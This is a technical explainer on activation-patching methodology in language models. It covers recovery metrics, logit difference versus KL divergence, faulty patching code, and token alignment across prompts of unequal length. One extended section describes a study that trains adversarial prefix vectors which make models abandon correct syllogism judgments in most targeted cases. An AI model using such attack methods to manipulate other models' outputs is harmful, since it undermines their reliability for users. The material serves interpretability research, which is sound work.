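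Random patches give a baseline for recovery. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) measures the margin between two answer letters in Gemma 2 2B, and runs 64 trials at random layers and token roles for each pair of prompts. On questions about what a rule requires or permits, only layers 7 and 8 at the final token passed its test. They still passed when the answers were swapped, but no location passed when the prompt was framed differently. So a good baseline doesn't guarantee that a location will hold for other wordings.

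### Which wrong answer to compare with

The same patch can get a different score if we compute the logit difference against a different wrong answer. In the patched run (1, 1, 4), recovery is 0.50 against the suggested answer. Against the third answer, the logit difference is −3 in both the target and the patched run, so recovery is 0.

The choice of wrong answer matters when the two prompts tend to produce different mistakes. Suppose a model asked for Australia's capital is most likely to confuse Canberra with Sydney, but one prompt includes a remark in favor of Melbourne before the question. The logit difference between Canberra and Sydney might barely change between the runs, even if the remark makes the model answer Melbourne. The comparison should therefore use Melbourne as the wrong answer in all three runs. Corrupting a prompt with noise doesn't point to a particular wrong answer,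 so Zhang and Nanda used the one from the matching swap.

For multiple-choice questions, a researcher can compare the right answer with all the options instead of choosing one wrong answer. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) subtracts the change in the average logit of all four options from the change in the right option's logit. This equals three quarters of the average change in logit difference between the right option and each of the three wrong ones. The result also rises if the patch only lowers the wrong options' logits. The paper's metric includes this effect deliberately, because a component may support the right answer by suppressing the wrong ones.

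Summing logits over sets of answers can also mislead when the sets differ in size. In a task where the model must complete a year with a later one, Zhang and Nanda summed the logits of all later years and subtracted the sum for all earlier ones. If the first year ends in 45, there are 54 later two-digit endings but only 45 earlier ones. A patch that raised the logit of every two-digit number by 1 would therefore raise the measure by 9 without favouring later years. Averaging the logits within each set would avoid this.

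### Answers of several tokens

Logit difference compares single tokens, but many answers have more than one. If a model splits numbers into digits, 45 and 40 begin with the same token, so the first token can't distinguish them.

Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, score the whole answer instead. They patch between bar charts in two models that read images, and feed each candidate answer to the model one token at a time:

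S(answer) = sum of log P(token | prompt, earlier tokens of the answer)

The margin S(right) − S(wrong) then replaces the logit difference in the recovery formula. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, patching the region where a bar's height had changed gave an average recovery of 0.78, while patching the unchanged part of the bar gave 0.33. Niu and colleagues didn't cap recovery at 0 or 1, but they checked that no pair of runs had a gap close to zero. A few tiny gaps can dominate an average of uncapped values. For example, if the gap is 0.1 and the patch shifts the margin by 0.2, recovery is 2.

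Longer answers tend to have lower summed log probabilities, so some researchers divide by the number of tokens. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) finds that this overcorrects when comparing verb forms. After early training, two-token singular verbs always had a higher average log probability than one-token plurals.

Summing has another advantage for measuring recovery, because a fixed penalty on the longer answer appears in all three runs and cancels out. Averaging gives the longer answer less weight. Suppose the right answer has two tokens and the wrong answer has one, and that moving from the target run to the source run raises the right answer's sum by 4 and lowers the wrong answer's by 4. With sums, a patch that lowers the wrong answer's sum by 4 and leaves the right answer's unchanged has a recovery of 4/8, or 0.50. With averages, the right answer's change counts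 as 2 and the wrong answer's as 4, so the same patch has a recovery of 4/6, or 0.67.

### What KL divergence adds

KL divergence compares the probabilities of every possible next token:

KL(source, patched) = sum over tokens of P_source × log(P_source / P_patched)

The effect of a patch is how much it reduces this distance from the source run. This measure doesn't require specifying a wrong answer, and it changes if a third answer takes over. In the three-answer example, the patch that restores the right answer therefore scores higher than the one that only removes the wrong answer.

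A drawback of KL divergence is that it also measures changes unrelated to the question. If a remark makes the model begin its answer with an apology, sites that control the apology will appear on the map, which could make a concentrated loss of the answer look diffuse.

KL divergence doesn't reliably detect harmful heads either. It detected both Negative Name Movers when Zhang and Nanda swapped the second name in the name task, but neither when they changed the first two names instead. Logit difference still detected both heads in the latter case.

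The choice of reference also matters. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) warns that KL divergence from the target run alone can reward a patch that moves the output away from both runs. It therefore tests a directional version:

KL(target, patched) − KL(source, patched)

The results were close to those for logit difference because, apart from a constant, the expression equals the sum over tokens of (P_source − P_target) × patched logit. This is a logit difference over the whole vocabulary, with the most weight on tokens whose probability differs most between the runs. In the three-answer example, the third answer is equally likely in both runs, so it adds nothing to the sum. Both patches then score 0.50 again, so the directional version does not distinguish them, though ordinary KL divergence did.

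The choice of metric sometimes makes little difference. *Weight Patching* (2026) compared KL divergence with similarity to an internal vector, and both metrics highlighted nearly the same heads and neurons. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures, since this takes little extra work once the patched runs exist. When the measures disagree, they trust logit difference most.

### Measures in studies from 2026

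Recent work often uses scaled differences between two answers. *For What Reason?* (2026) compares the logits of "able" and "unable". *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) compares an opening bracket, which starts a citation, with a full stop. It keeps only examples where the two runs clearly favour opposite tokens, which should also prevent tiny gaps between the runs.

*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares the first tokens of "safer" and "riskier", and averages recovery over both patching directions. That average can hide how components combine. Component A averages 0.5 in both the toy AND and OR circuits, as it would if A and B each contributed half of the answer.

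Other studies measure the logit of a single answer token. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), for example, reports the average absolute change in that logit. Taking absolute values hides whether a patch helped or hurt. It also prevents small random changes from canceling out in the average, so they could add a diffuse background to the map.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) reports raw changes in probability. The prompts tell Qwen2.5-7B not to use a particular word, and the patches copy in the last position's state from a run without that instruction. Where the model had obeyed, patching raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.24 at layer 26 and 0.38 at layer 27. Layer 27 is the last layer, so patching it must reproduce the source run's output, and 0.38 is therefore the average gap between the two runs. Dividing the raw changes by this gap gives a recovery of 0.63 at layer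 26 and at most about 0.18 at layers 24 and 25.

The average is harder to interpret for prompts where the model disobeyed. The instruction lowered the word's probability on some of these prompts and raised it on others, so effects with opposite signs partly cancel. Separate results for the two groups would show how much they cancel.

### When recovery is the same at every layer

A map with the same value everywhere may result from the model, the measure or a fault in the code. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* contains two such maps. The study used 300 questions about finance, medicine and transport, each with a right and a wrong one-token continuation. It copied states from the run with the right token into the run with the wrong one, one layer at a time, and measured recovery on the right token's logit alone.

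In StableLM-2 1.6B, recovery was about 1 or higher at every depth, including the first layer, and averaged 1.38 on one group of questions. The study traced this to a fault in its patching code. StableLM-2 stores its layers under a different name, which put the saved states out of step with the layers that received them, so the code inserted a nearly finished state at every depth. The study excluded the model from its conclusions.

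It also claims, too strongly, that recovery can't legitimately exceed 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a patch can overshoot the source run, and the film-review patches in Pythia-410m reached about 120% recovery. A value above 1 is a reason to inspect the code, and the lack of any variation with depth was further evidence of a fault.

Another problem is that the design as described should produce a flat map even without a fault. The two runs share the whole question and differ only in the last token. Patching that token's state at any layer therefore replaces everything that differs between the runs, so recovery should be exactly 1 at every layer. Patching any earlier position should give exactly 0, because the states there are identical. StableLM-2's results don't fit this, since recovery at the last token should be 1 on every question. Neither do the results for LLaMA-2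 13B, whose patches the study considers valid, because its average was close to 0 with a standard deviation of about 1. The study's sample items have whole sentences as continuations, so the runs may have differed in more than one token. If they didn't, the LLaMA-2 patches were probably faulty too.

Even with sound patches, an average near 0 could mean either that the process is spread over many layers or that it needs only two sites, as in the toy AND circuit. It could also hide effects that cancel out. If recovery were +1 on half of the questions and −1 on the other half, the average would be 0 and the standard deviation 1, even though every patch had a large effect. And because the study tracked only the right token's logit, patching a layer could remove the wrong answer without restoring the right one and still score 0, like the first patch in the three-answer example. Results for individual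 questions and for both logits would test these last two explanations without new patched runs.

Software faults can also make a map 0 everywhere. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) reports that its code loaded a model with an attention weight missing, so different prompts gave identical states at the last position. Copying one of those states into another run would change nothing. The project now stops any run in which different prompts give identical states.

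A second check is the identity patch, which copies a run's own states back into the same run and should leave the output unchanged. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B failed this check in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026), which treats their weak patching results as a probable fault rather than as evidence against its findings. Rana added a similar check after discovering that the study's first version had reused a stored state that earlier patches had altered.

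A third check is to patch the readout, where recovery must be 1.000. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that value but draws its evidence from the previous layer, where recovery was 97.5% on one task and 98.4% on another.

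## The same syllogism shifted by a learned prefix

*Logical Judgments Under Pressure*, a July 2026 study by Brian Chen, gives a clean example of a question that changes position but not wording. Chen trained short sequences of vectors that, when placed before the question, make models abandon correct judgments about syllogisms, and then patched between runs with and without this prefix.

### A prefix made of vectors

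Each syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, such as "All R are Q, all Q are P, therefore all R are P". The model must judge either whether the conclusion follows (validity) or whether all three statements can be true together (satisfiability). Chen computed the right answers for 256 logical forms and worded each form in four ways, from meaningful words to random strings.

The prefix is a sequence of m vectors, 8 or 16 in this study, placed in front of the prompt's embeddings. Training adjusts only these vectors, not the model's weights. Some prefixes push the model from "unsatisfiable" to "satisfiable" and others from "valid" to "invalid". No extra premise could justify either change, since adding one can't make contradictory statements consistent or stop a conclusion from following. The prompt also tells the model to ignore anything before the instruction.

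The prefixes worked on logical forms that were not used to train them. With new wordings and rephrased prompts, they overturned 72% to 90% of the targeted correct answers in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 53% to 72% in Qwen3-8B and 40% to 56% in Gemma 4 31B. Much of this effect was a general preference for one answer. In Qwen3.6, adding 2 to the preferred answer's score without any prefix overturned 75% of the "unsatisfiable" answers and 78% of the "valid" ones.

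### Which state lands on which word

Here the source run has no prefix and the target run has one. Chen aligned the runs by content, copying each token's state from position i to position i + m and leaving the prefix's states unchanged.

The alternative is to align by index and copy position 1 to position 1, position 2 to position 2 and so on. Suppose the prompt is "All ravens are birds", with one token per word, and the prefix has two vectors:

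| Position in the prefixed run | What stands there | State received, by content | State received, by index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | prefix vector 1 | none | All |
| 2 | prefix vector 2 | none | ravens |
| 3 | All | All | are |
| 4 | ravens | ravens | birds |
| 5 | are | are | none |
| 6 | birds | birds | none |

Aligning the prompts by index overwrites the prefix, puts the state of "are" on "All" and that of "birds" on "ravens", and leaves the last two words unpatched. With a prefix of eight vectors, the state of the prompt's last token would land eight positions too early. A patch meant for the answer position would miss it and probably show no recovery, even if the whole change were stored there, so the change would wrongly appear diffuse.

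Counting from the end of the prompt aligns the tokens correctly here because the two inputs differ only at the beginning. This no longer works if a part in the middle changes length. In models that don't add position vectors to their embeddings, you can easily check the alignment by confirming that every aligned pair of prompt tokens has identical states before the first layer.

### Three patches at a late layer

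Chen used a margin instead of the logit difference. The margin is the score of the answer that the prefix favours minus the score of the original answer. The table gives average recoveries at the last layer tested before the final one. The cases are those in which the prefix flipped the answer, selected from runs with especially effective prefixes.

| Model | Cases | Layer | All prompt tokens | Answer token | Syllogism tokens |
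|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 36 | 35 of 40 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 32 of 36 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 48 | 53 of 60 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The "answer token" is the last token before the model's answer. Chen left out the final layer because patching this token there is nearly the same as reading off the unprefixed answer.

Restoring the syllogism's states at layer 35 of 40 may come too late to change the answer, because later tokens have already had many layers in which to attend to the syllogism. The patch alone therefore doesn't show that the prefix leaves the model's processing of the premises unchanged, although that may be true and would fit a general bias toward one answer.

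*Represented but misread* (2026) describes the same limitation. It exchanged states between versions of a model before and after post-training, while both read the same text. At layer 16, exchanging the text's states transferred at most 22% of the difference between the versions. Exchanging those of the few tokens after the text (the German cue "Antwort:", meaning "Answer:") transferred 42% to 49% in three cases and the whole difference in a fourth. But the text's states had an effect at layer 8 in one of the models, with a different prompt. Chen's patches at an early and a middle layer are therefore a better test of the syllogisms' premises than the late ones.

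A low value from the answer-token patch doesn't show that the answer position held nothing relevant, because later layers can still get information from all the other prompt tokens, which the prefix has altered, and from the prefix itself. This patch alone would suggest that Qwen3.6 and Gemma determine the answer only in their last few layers, while the answer position in Qwen3-8B already holds nearly half of the change.

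### Is the scored answer a single token?

For Gemma's validity task, the answer-token patch was unlikely to show much. The prompt ends before the answer line, and Chen compared the scores of the strings "Answer: 1" and "Answer: 0". The tokens of "Answer:" add the same amount to both scores and cancel in the margin, so the margin depends only on the choice between 1 and 0, which the model makes at the end of this added text. The patched token comes earlier and directly predicts only the word "Answer". It can influence the digit only if later layers read from it, so we would expect a recovery near 0 even if the activations at the end of the added text fully determine the digit. The 24 validity cases, half of Gemma's total, had a recovery of 0.012.

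The broad patch also skips the added tokens' own states, yet recovery on these 24 cases was 0.79. Taken at face value, this means Gemma's last few layers retrieve most of the answer afresh from the prompt. Also patching the final added token would show how much of the answer it already held.

The template for answers A and B already ends in "Answer:", so the letter may be a single token there. If it is, the answer-token patch acts at the position where the model selects the answer. But some tokenizers split off the space before a digit or letter, and the patch would then miss that position again. Printing the token IDs of both candidate answers would show which case applies to each model and format.

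### What the broad patch leaves open

Copying all the prompt tokens restores roughly three quarters or more of the original margin in every model. This shows that patching can interrupt the change at that layer, but not which tokens carry it, because the patch replaces everything except the prefix. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* patches the residual stream at only one position, on the grounds that all-position patches are uninformative.

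The broad patch covers the instruction, the syllogism, the rule that assigns letters to answers, and the answer cue. Chen patched the syllogism and the last token separately, but not the instruction, the letter rule or the whole cue. A few of these tokens could be responsible for results that look like a change spread over the prompt.

The letter rule is a plausible candidate. Chen varied whether A or B stood for "valid", and the prefix's effect followed the meaning rather than the letter. The model must therefore combine its preference with a rule such as "Answer A if valid, B if invalid". This rule comes after the syllogism, so states at the syllogism can't already encode which letter to choose.

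The instruction comes before the syllogism, so its states can't depend on which syllogism follows. If restoring the instruction's states alone brought back the right answer, the prefix would probably be acting through a general preference rather than a misreading of the premises. It would also help to restore everything except one region at a time, because when two regions must both be restored to recover the answer, patching either one alone can have no effect.

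High recovery doesn't guarantee that the right answer returns. In Qwen3.6, the selected prefixes moved the margin by 13.58 on average, so a recovery of 0.80 would leave about 2.7 of that shift. A bonus of only 2 overturned three quarters of the "unsatisfiable" answers. If both analyses use the same score scale, many patched runs may still give the wrong answer. Reporting how often the right answer returns, alongside recovery, would show whether they do.

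### What position leaves in a copied state

In models with learned position embeddings, such as GPT-2, a copied state retains some information about its old position. The patch therefore changes the position information as well as undoing the effect of the prefix.

Shifting a sentence's position can change a model's output even when no text is added. Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, gave sentences higher position numbers without putting anything in front of them. GPT-2 assigned more than 70% of the sentences in a grammar test their highest probability at their normal positions, and its accuracy on the test fell as the shift grew.

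The three models in the syllogism study use rotary embeddings instead. These add nothing to the residual stream. Within each attention layer, the model compares a query from the token that is reading with a key from the token it might read from, and first rotates both by angles that depend on their positions. For one pair of features, the contribution to the attention score is

|q| |k| cos(φ + (a − b)θ)

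Here φ is the angle between query and key before rotation, a and b are their positions, and θ is a fixed angle. Only the distance a − b matters, as *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) also explains. If token 20 attends to token 12, the distance is 8. A prefix of 16 vectors shifts them to positions 36 and 28, so the distance is still 8. The rotation happens after the patch, so a copied state gets the angle for its new position.

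In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) tested this difference with text classifiers. They put padding before the text and masked it so that no other token could attend to it. For classifiers built on GPT-2, changing the amount of padding changed the predicted label in about one in five comparisons. When they assigned positions only to the real tokens, the labels no longer changed. The same kind of padding changed no labels in Qwen3, which uses rotary embeddings.

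Rotary models can still store information about position in their states, because a later token has more tokens before it to attend to. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) lowered the position numbers of tokens 400 to 600 and found little change in the parts of the state that track position. Preventing these tokens from attending to the first 400 changed those parts much more. A copied state may therefore reflect how many tokens came before it in the source run. The copied states in the broad patch are all consistent with one another in this respect, but those in a narrow patch sit next to states from a longer run. This mismatch is probably small when the prefix adds only 8 or 16 vectors to a much longer prompt.

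### Why recovery stops short of 1

The broad patch isn't a complete cut, because every later layer can still read the prefix.

The designs of the larger models allow later tokens to attend to the prefix even in the final layer. Google DeepMind's official model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, describes a mixture of local layers, which attend only to the last 1,024 tokens, and global layers, which attend to the whole text. The final layer is always global. The study's prompts are probably short enough for the local layers to reach the prefix too.

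Qwen3.6, by contrast, uses attention only in every fourth layer. The other layers are recurrent and pass a running summary from token to token instead of accessing each earlier token directly. *Architectural Comparison*, a discussion post on Hugging Face, gives this layout for Qwen3.6, and Qwen's model card gives the same one for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The prefix can influence every layer after the patched one, including at least three recurrent layers and one attention layer.

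Suppose we repeat the broad patch but hide the prefix from all the later layers. The prompt tokens then have the same states and the same distances from one another as in the source run. Kasa and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, a common shift in position leaves the output unchanged. For a one-token answer, recovery should then be exactly 1, apart from rounding. The missing 0.18 to 0.26 therefore comes from the later layers' access to the prefix rather than from wrong position numbers. (In Gemma's validity task, some of it could also come from the unpatched tokens of the answer string.)

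Hiding the prefix, like a complete cut, would also test the patching code. This test is best run in full precision. The syllogism study used bfloat16, a less precise number format in which Kasa and colleagues saw one predicted probability move by 56.7 percentage points when only the batch shape changed.

### The first token loses its place

The first token in a text can attend only to itself. In many models its state becomes very large and nearly the same whatever the word is, and attention heads in later layers give it much of their attention. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B creates this state within two layers, even without the special start token that normally opens its inputs.

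A prefix takes over the first position, so the first prompt token may lose this role in the prefixed run. The broad patch then copies its old state back in, at position m + 1, which may give the patched run two sinks. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, produced a similar situation by exchanging the start token with the token at position 16. They measured the share of attention heads that, on average, gave a position more than 30% of their attention:

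| Model | Position 1 after the exchange | Position 16 after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.89 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.17 | 0.64 |

Before the exchange, the share at position 16 was close to 0 in all three. Kiya and colleagues also ran Qwen2-7B without a start token and forced token 16 to attend only to itself. Token 16 then became a sink for 51% of heads, while position 1 remained a sink for 73%.

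The broad patch restores the first prompt token, but neither narrow patch does. If the restored token acts as a second attention sink, it could draw attention away from the prefix and raise recovery for reasons unrelated to the syllogism. It is not known whether this happens in the three models of the syllogism study. The effect may be weaker in Qwen3.6 because it uses gated attention, which Peng and colleagues describe as able to do the same job as a sink. In Gemma, the start token may keep its role after the shift. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that the very large activations in Gemma 7B and two Gemma 2 models appeared only when the start token was present. Repeating the broad patch without the first prompt token would be a simple check.

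### Separating the shift from what was added

The study's random prefixes have the same length and overall size as the learned ones, so they shift the prompt by the same amount. Chen also shuffled the order of the learned vectors. The table shows how far each kind of prefix moved the final margin on average.

| Model | Learned prefix | Same vectors, shuffled | Random prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13.58 | 4.04 | −0.10 |
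| Qwen3-8B | 19.43 | 16.86 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 18.28 | 1.34 | 0.21 |

The random prefixes show that neither the shift nor the loss of the first position is enough to explain the models' changed answers. They aren't perfectly neutral, however, since in one split of the data they overturned 24% of the targeted validity answers in Qwen3.6, compared with 94% for the learned prefixes. Random vectors are also unlike ordinary text, so they can't show what an irrelevant sentence of the same length would do. Chen searched separately for neutral phrases that change answers. The selected phrases overturned up to 12.5% of the targeted answers on the examples used to choose them, but none on the test examples.

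These controls concern the models' answers, whereas the patches still copy states from a run with no prefix at all. To test whether the shift affects the map, the source run needs something of equal length in front of the prompt. The main options differ in what they hold constant:

| Added to the source run | Same position numbers | First prompt token displaced | Later tokens can read the addition |
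|---|---|---|---|
| Masked padding | yes | no | no |
| Neutral text or unmasked padding | yes | yes | yes |
| Random vectors | yes | yes | yes |
| Shuffled learned vectors | yes | yes | yes |

Masked padding changes only the position numbers, so it matters for a model like GPT-2 but should change nothing in a purely rotary model. Neutral text is the closest match for an ordinary remark before a question. Unmasked padding needs testing before anyone treats it as neutral. *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* (2025) tests it by adding up to 128 unmasked padding tokens and comparing hidden states, answer quality, bias and safety with the unpadded run.

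For the syllogisms, a good source run would use a random prefix of the same length that leaves the answer correct. Alignment by content and by index would then agree, and a researcher could repeat all three patches. If the broad patch still recovered about 0.8 and the narrow ones stayed near their old values, the difference in length would explain little of the original map. The learned prefix would also have a counterpart in the source run, so the researcher could replace its states alone, layer by layer. Recovery should fall to 0 at the depth where the states of the rest of the prompt already contain everything the answer needs from the prefix.

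A second control copies states from the bare prompt into a run with a random prefix. The gap between these runs is tiny, so the raw change in margin is a better measure than recovery. Any large change would come from the patch itself.

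## Prompts whose matching parts differ in token count

In *Logical Judgments Under Pressure*, a prefix moved every word of the question by the same number of positions, so each token still had an exact counterpart. Names, dates and phrases are harder to match when one version has more tokens than the other. If "May" becomes "the end of September", one token has to correspond to four, and every later word moves by three positions. Researchers can discard such pairs, calculate where each copied state should go, or label parts of the text by role.

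### Discarding pairs of unequal length

*Spontaneous Context Restoration* takes the simplest approach, which is to patch only when the corruption leaves the token count unchanged. It corrupts prompts by replacing words, misspelling them, dropping tokens or adding distractors. Dropped tokens and distractors change the count, so it excludes them from patching, along with any replacements or misspellings that do the same. The patching results therefore can't show how the models handle distractors, the corruption most similar to a misleading remark.

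Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, applied a stricter filter to drug names. Many of these names end in a suffix that marks the drug's class, such as "-cillin" for certain antibiotics. To find out whether models recognise a drug from its suffix or from the whole name, Mo and colleagues replaced either part, or both, with invented syllables:

| | Real suffix | Invented suffix |
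|---|---|---|
| Real stem | ampicillin | ampiglimto |
| Invented stem | dimicillin | dimiglimto |

The invented parts were about as long as the originals, but that doesn't guarantee equal token counts. For patching, Mo and colleagues kept a set of four names only if the names had the same number of tokens and the full prompts did too. The target answer's probability also had to be more than 0.1 higher with the real name than with the fully invented one. They started with ten invented variants of each of 653 real drugs, or 6,530 sets, and kept 168, three for each of 56 drugs.

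Another of their results suggests how many drugs each condition removed. In the two models they mainly patched, the gap in probability on multiple-choice questions was not reliably above 0.1 for 384 of the drugs (OLMo-3-7B) and 250 of the drugs (Qwen2.5-7B). The length condition probably removed most of the remaining 269 drugs in OLMo-3-7B and 403 in Qwen2.5-7B.

The drug names that pass the filters may not be typical. Tokenizers tend to give common strings their own tokens, so a well-known drug name often has fewer tokens than an invented name of similar length, and a filter for equal counts favours rarer drugs. On the multiple-choice questions, OLMo depended more on the suffix when a drug was rare in its training data, although the rank correlation was only −0.21. The length filter may therefore favour names that show the suffix effect Mo and colleagues were studying. The probability condition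 could have the opposite effect by removing obscure names that the model treats like nonsense.

Mo and colleagues also have evidence against a strong bias. They compared each real name's tokens with an ideal split between stem and suffix. Across three models and two tasks, dependence on the suffix did not correlate significantly with the token count relative to that split, or with how far the token boundaries differed from it. But they analyzed only the real names, and did not examine whether all four versions matched. Comparing the 56 surviving drugs with the other 597 would test the bias more directly.

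Equal counts also don't guarantee that tokens at the same position cover the same part of a word. Suppose a tokenizer splits one name as dimi-cil-lin and another as di-mig-limto. Both have three tokens, but the second token is part of the suffix in the first name and straddles the boundary before the suffix in the second.

When Mo and colleagues restored the real suffix, the effect was strongest at the last token of the drug name in early layers and at the last token of the prompt in later ones. In Meditron3, a medical version of Qwen2.5, the largest gain in probability was 0.176 at the name's last token, 0.086 at the second-to-last and 0.023 or less at earlier ones. If the suffixes of the discarded names are split into more tokens, their effects might be more spread out, and the measured peak would be too narrow to represent drug names in general. A simple check is to patch only the last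 token of the name in the discarded pairs, since the last tokens correspond even when the names differ in length.

Researchers can also write prompts to a fixed length. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, a June 2026 study by Ian Rios-Sialer and colleagues, includes 200 pairs of 34-token prompts that ask Qwen3-4B whether a seven-token goal is short-term or long-term. The researchers patched only the 160 pairs that the model classified correctly. Some of the other pairs had oddly worded goals, such as "catalog moon lore from old hill folk". The fixed length may have encouraged such wording, so this approach can also limit which prompts the map describes.

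### Interpolating between section markers

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also used longer prompts that offer a choice between two rewards, such as $20,000 in 6 months or $500,000 in 10 years. Some of these prompts add a deadline. To line up prompts of different lengths, the researchers matched them at fixed points called anchors, which include section markers (such as TASK, CONSTRAINT and ACTION), option labels, amounts and times.

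Suppose two neighbouring anchors are at positions a and b in the source prompt and at a′ and b′ in the target prompt. A state at source position p then goes to

p′ = a′ + (p − a) / (b − a) × (b′ − a′)

A state halfway between two anchors in the source prompt therefore goes halfway between the matching anchors in the target prompt. If that position falls outside the prompt, the state goes to the nearest valid position.

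For example, let a five-token field, "Deadline is eight months away", correspond to a nine-token field, "Deadline is two years and six months from today", with one token per word. In both prompts "Deadline" is an anchor at position 40. The next anchor is at position 45 in the source and 49 in the target, so p′ = 40 + (p − 40) × 9/5. Rounding to the nearest position gives:

| Source word | Position | Calculated position | Target word that it replaces |
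|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 40 | 40.0 | Deadline |
| is | 41 | 41.8 | two |
| eight | 42 | 43.6 | and |
| months | 43 | 45.4 | six |
| away | 44 | 47.2 | from |

Only the state of "Deadline" is copied to its counterpart. The state of "eight" is copied to "and", while "is", "years", "months" and "today" keep their old states. Adding an anchor that links "eight" to "two" would fix that pair, but the state of "months" would then be copied to "and".

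Such errors can make a map look falsely diffuse or falsely localized. Suppose the source run stores the deadline mainly at "eight". Copying that state onto "and" may do little, because the target prompt still contains "two years" and "six months". The map would then look diffuse even though one word was responsible. If the patch does change the answer, a map labelled with the target's words would show a false peak at "and". Printing the aligned pairs of words, as in the table, makes the problem easy to spot.

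Interpolation didn't remove the need to filter pairs either. Rios-Sialer and colleagues kept 71 pairs from 4,588 generated prompts, each with a valid alignment and a clear difference in the model's preference. In 57 of these pairs both prompts had a deadline, in 10 neither did, and in 4 only one did.

When only one prompt has a deadline, the words that set the deadline have no counterpart in the other prompt. Rios-Sialer and colleagues examine one such pair in detail. The longer prompt has 166 tokens, 24 of which set a deadline of 8 months, and the shorter has 142. Qwen3-4B chose the $20,000 in 6 months with the deadline and the $500,000 in 10 years without it.

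The researchers report that their alignment mapped the deadline onto the ACTION section of the shorter prompt. Their formula should have kept it in the preceding section, because both prompts contain the ACTION marker and the formula can't map a state from before an anchor to a position after it. Either way, the states of "8 months" replace those of unrelated words.

They then patched different positions in both directions. Copying states from the prompt with the deadline into the one without it had the largest effect around positions 130 to 140, where the answer begins. Copying in the other direction did the most damage around positions 95 to 105, within the deadline. They conclude that the model stores the deadline in one place and reads it in another.

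That is plausible, but the contrast could also come from the alignment. Copying almost any unrelated state onto the deadline may erase it, while copying a fragment of the deadline onto an unrelated word may transfer little information about it. The conclusion would be stronger if the contrast also appeared in prompt pairs with two different deadlines of equal length, where every word has a true counterpart.

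### Labelling spans by role

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, a February 2025 paper by Tal Haklay and colleagues, matches whole stretches of text instead of single tokens. It aims to find circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that are enough to perform a task. Each connection, or edge, runs from a component that writes information to one that reads it.

Patching every edge separately would take too long. On the name task, counting each edge separately at every position gives about 590,000 edges in GPT-2 small and about 26 million in Llama 3 8B. Haklay and colleagues therefore estimate the effect of patching an edge from u to v:

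score ≈ (output of u in counterfactual run − output of u in original run) · gradient at v

The gradient measures how strongly a small change in v's input would affect the answer, and one backward pass provides the gradients for all edges. The estimate is exact only if the answer changes linearly between the two states. For attention between positions, the method first recalculates the attention head's output with one component swapped, either the later token's query or the earlier token's key or value. The query and key determine how much the head attends to the earlier token, and the value is the content the head copies from that token.

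To combine scores from prompts of different lengths, Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into spans, using an ordered list of roles called a schema. In sentences about how long an event lasted, "war" and "Black Plague" both have the role of subject, although the second has more tokens. The score of an edge between two spans is

span score = average over prompts of (sum of all token-edge scores between the two spans)

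Suppose an edge from the subject to the end of the prompt scores 6 for "war". For "Black Plague", it scores 4 at the first token and 2 at the second, a total of 6. The span score is then 6. Averaging position by position would combine "Plague" in one sentence with "lasted" in the other.

The sum tends to be larger for longer spans because they contain more token edges. A five-token subject with a score of 2 at each token would total 10, more than "war" with its single score of 6, so it helps to report the largest score within each span alongside the sum.

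The schema also solves only part of the alignment problem. It combines results from different pairs of prompts, but the subtraction in the score still needs matching positions within each pair. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) uses the method to study how models rate texts, and still uses pairs with equal token counts. If only one prompt contains a misleading remark, labelling the remark makes the results easier to summarise, but the other prompt still has no corresponding states to subtract.

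Labelling thousands of tokens by hand is slow, so Haklay and colleagues automated it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude drafted schemas from three groups of five prompts, then merged the schemas into one. If the merged schema worked for at least 80% of these prompts, Claude used it to label the whole dataset.

In one version, the researchers also told Claude which tokens strongly influenced the studied model's answer. They calculated this influence from each token's embedding and its gradient. Claude then gave tokens that were important in many prompts a span of their own.

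A labelling was valid if it assigned every token to one span and kept the spans in order. In the best of three runs for each task and model, 92% to 100% of the labellings were valid, and 82% to 100% of the span labels agreed with a human's. In the worst single run, only 48% of the labellings were valid. The researchers removed invalid labellings but kept incorrect ones, which they had no general way to detect automatically. A wrong label adds a token's score to the wrong span, which could make an effect at one word appear spread over two parts of the sentence.

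### Adding up scores over positions

Many circuit methods give each edge one score by adding up its effects over all positions in the prompt. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) kept a separate score for each position, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still adds up each component's scores across positions.

One problem is that opposite effects cancel. In this made-up example, edge A has by far the strongest effects but ranks last by its sum:

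| Edge | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Sum | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +8 | −7 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| B | +1 | +1 | +1 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 0 | +1 | +1 | 2 | 1 |

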